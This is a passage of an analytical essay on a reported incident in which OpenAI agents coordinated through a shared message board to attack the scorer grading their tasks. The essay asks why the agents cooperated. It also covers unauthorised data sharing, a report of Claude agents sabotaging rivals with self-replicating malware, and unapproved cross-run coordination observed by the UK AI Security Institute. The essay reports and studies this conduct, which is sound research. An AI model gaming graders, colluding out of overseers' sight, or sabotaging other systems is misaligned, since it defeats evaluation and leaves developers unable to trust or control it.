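The agents referred to one another as peers and to the group as a team, a "collective" or a "swarm". Some commentators suspect that the word "swarm" itself spread a group identity, because an agent that reads messages addressed to a swarm may start to behave as it thinks a member should. Others think the agents were helping each other in the hope that one of them would find a method that worked for all.

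The published reasoning contains evidence for both views, sometimes in the same passage. One agent noted that helping a peer would not benefit its own task, but that the collective might find a general method if somebody had more time. If the agent did help, it had in mind a common project from which it could still gain.

The agents' wording is weak evidence that they felt part of a group. They wrote "we" even when they meant only themselves, and one that refused to take part wrote "We won't." Another thought about keeping a method off the board "to avoid swarm and service patch", so it saw the swarm as something that might spoil its plans. OpenAI illustrates the name with the remark "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary", which could be a declaration of loyalty or an admission that the agent had drifted from its task.

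A better test would compare agents that used the name with agents that did not. If the name created loyalty, agents should have become more willing to take risks for others after adopting it. If they adopted it only after they had begun to cooperate, it probably described what they were already doing. Neither OpenAI nor the outside investigators published such a comparison.

### Four explanations for the cooperation

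The best-supported explanation for the cooperation is that the agents shared a task and an obstacle. Agents with impossible tasks were far more likely to use the board, and nearly all of those in the sample joined the attack to learn about the scorer. The agent that coordinated much of the earlier work also seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face when the attack produced nothing useful for its plans. But a shared obstacle does not explain why agents helped others when the helpers could no longer benefit, or why they took instructions from strangers so readily.

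Training to collaborate could explain both. OpenAI trains its models to divide work among several agents through an official communication tool. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes rare cases during training in which agents without the tool left notes for each other in shared systems. In one training run that contributed to the main model in the attack, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. OpenAI believes the habit spread from collaboration training to situations where agents were supposed to work alone.

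That is plausible, but OpenAI did not report a comparison with a similar model that had never received the collaboration training. The agents may also have learned to contact each other because it raised their scores. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, considers this possibility more worrying. Developers can change a particular kind of training if that is the cause, but agents could discover a generally useful strategy under many kinds of training.

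The agents were also nearly identical. About 95% of those in the attack ran on one internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. A search for agents that had used the main board found 1,074 transcripts from the internal model and 122 from Sol. These rough figures imply that about 60% of the internal model's agents on the board joined the attack, compared with about 30% of Sol's. The gap may be due to differences in persistence or running time rather than loyalty.

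Similarity seems to have made communication easier. Agents often understood messages that looked far too short for a newcomer to follow, and Wijk and colleagues suggest that similar models working on similar tasks already shared the missing context. Agents also came up with the same ideas independently. The founder of the main board did not know that others had opened a board about five hours earlier, and two agents separately invented personal mailboxes. This is evidence that the agents could predict and understand each other, but not that they valued each other's success.

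Group identity could explain why agents helped when they could expect no repayment, but so could a trained habit of helping teammates or a very slight regard for others, which was all those sacrifices required. Laboratory researchers separated these causes by hiding or shuffling group names, but nobody controlled what agents on the board knew about each other. Many agents named themselves after their tasks, and some with identical tasks formed teams, so the most visible groups were based on the agents' work.

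The record shows that a common aim mattered a great deal, but it cannot separate the effects of collaboration training, similarity and identity. Almost every participant ran on the same model, so they had the same training and makeup. Other researchers cannot rerun the test with one of these changed, because OpenAI has deactivated the internal model and restricted access to it. The outside investigators could not query it either.

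### No victory and nothing to divide

The agents never reached the situation in which former allies must decide how to treat each other, because the group shrank before its members had either succeeded or fallen out. They did not find a general way to fool the scorer during the period the investigators studied. Early on 12 July, many of them, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment, probably because something outside the group ended their runs.

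Success would not have tested the agents' cooperation much anyway, because every agent could have passed. To be comparable to the Balkan League, they would have needed something to fight over, such as a limited number of passes or enough computing power for only half of them. We also can't infer much from their patience with each other about how they would have behaved if one could have gained by disabling its partners.

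Anderson recounts an Anthropic experiment suggesting that similar agents can turn on each other when their aims conflict. Anthropic had Claude agents work on the same code but gave them slightly different goals, such as converting it to different programming languages. The agents tried to stop and shut down their rivals, and some escalated to sabotage with "increasingly aggressive, self-replicating malware". Anthropic created the conflict, and the agents had not first worked together against a common obstacle, so this was not a conflict between former allies. The result still counts strongly against the idea that having the same developer is enough to keep AI agents at peace.

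Anderson also reports that the UK's AI Security Institute saw instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 cooperate without approval. They used public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs, and used accounts that other agents had created. As with OpenAI's models, the agents that worked together came from a single developer.

Public meeting places for agents could bring together models from different companies. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months leading up to Hugging Face* (2026) describes spaces on Hugging Face's site where people can click a button to add an agent, and the agents coordinate through a shared message board. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said this was why he was "not so surprised" by what OpenAI's agents had done. But people send their agents to these spaces to collaborate, so cooperation there is not evidence of what the agents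 would do unasked. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, has a similar problem, because people set up the agents and can tell them what to post. To study loyalty between different companies' models in such places, researchers would need to know which model each agent ran on and what its owner had told it to do.
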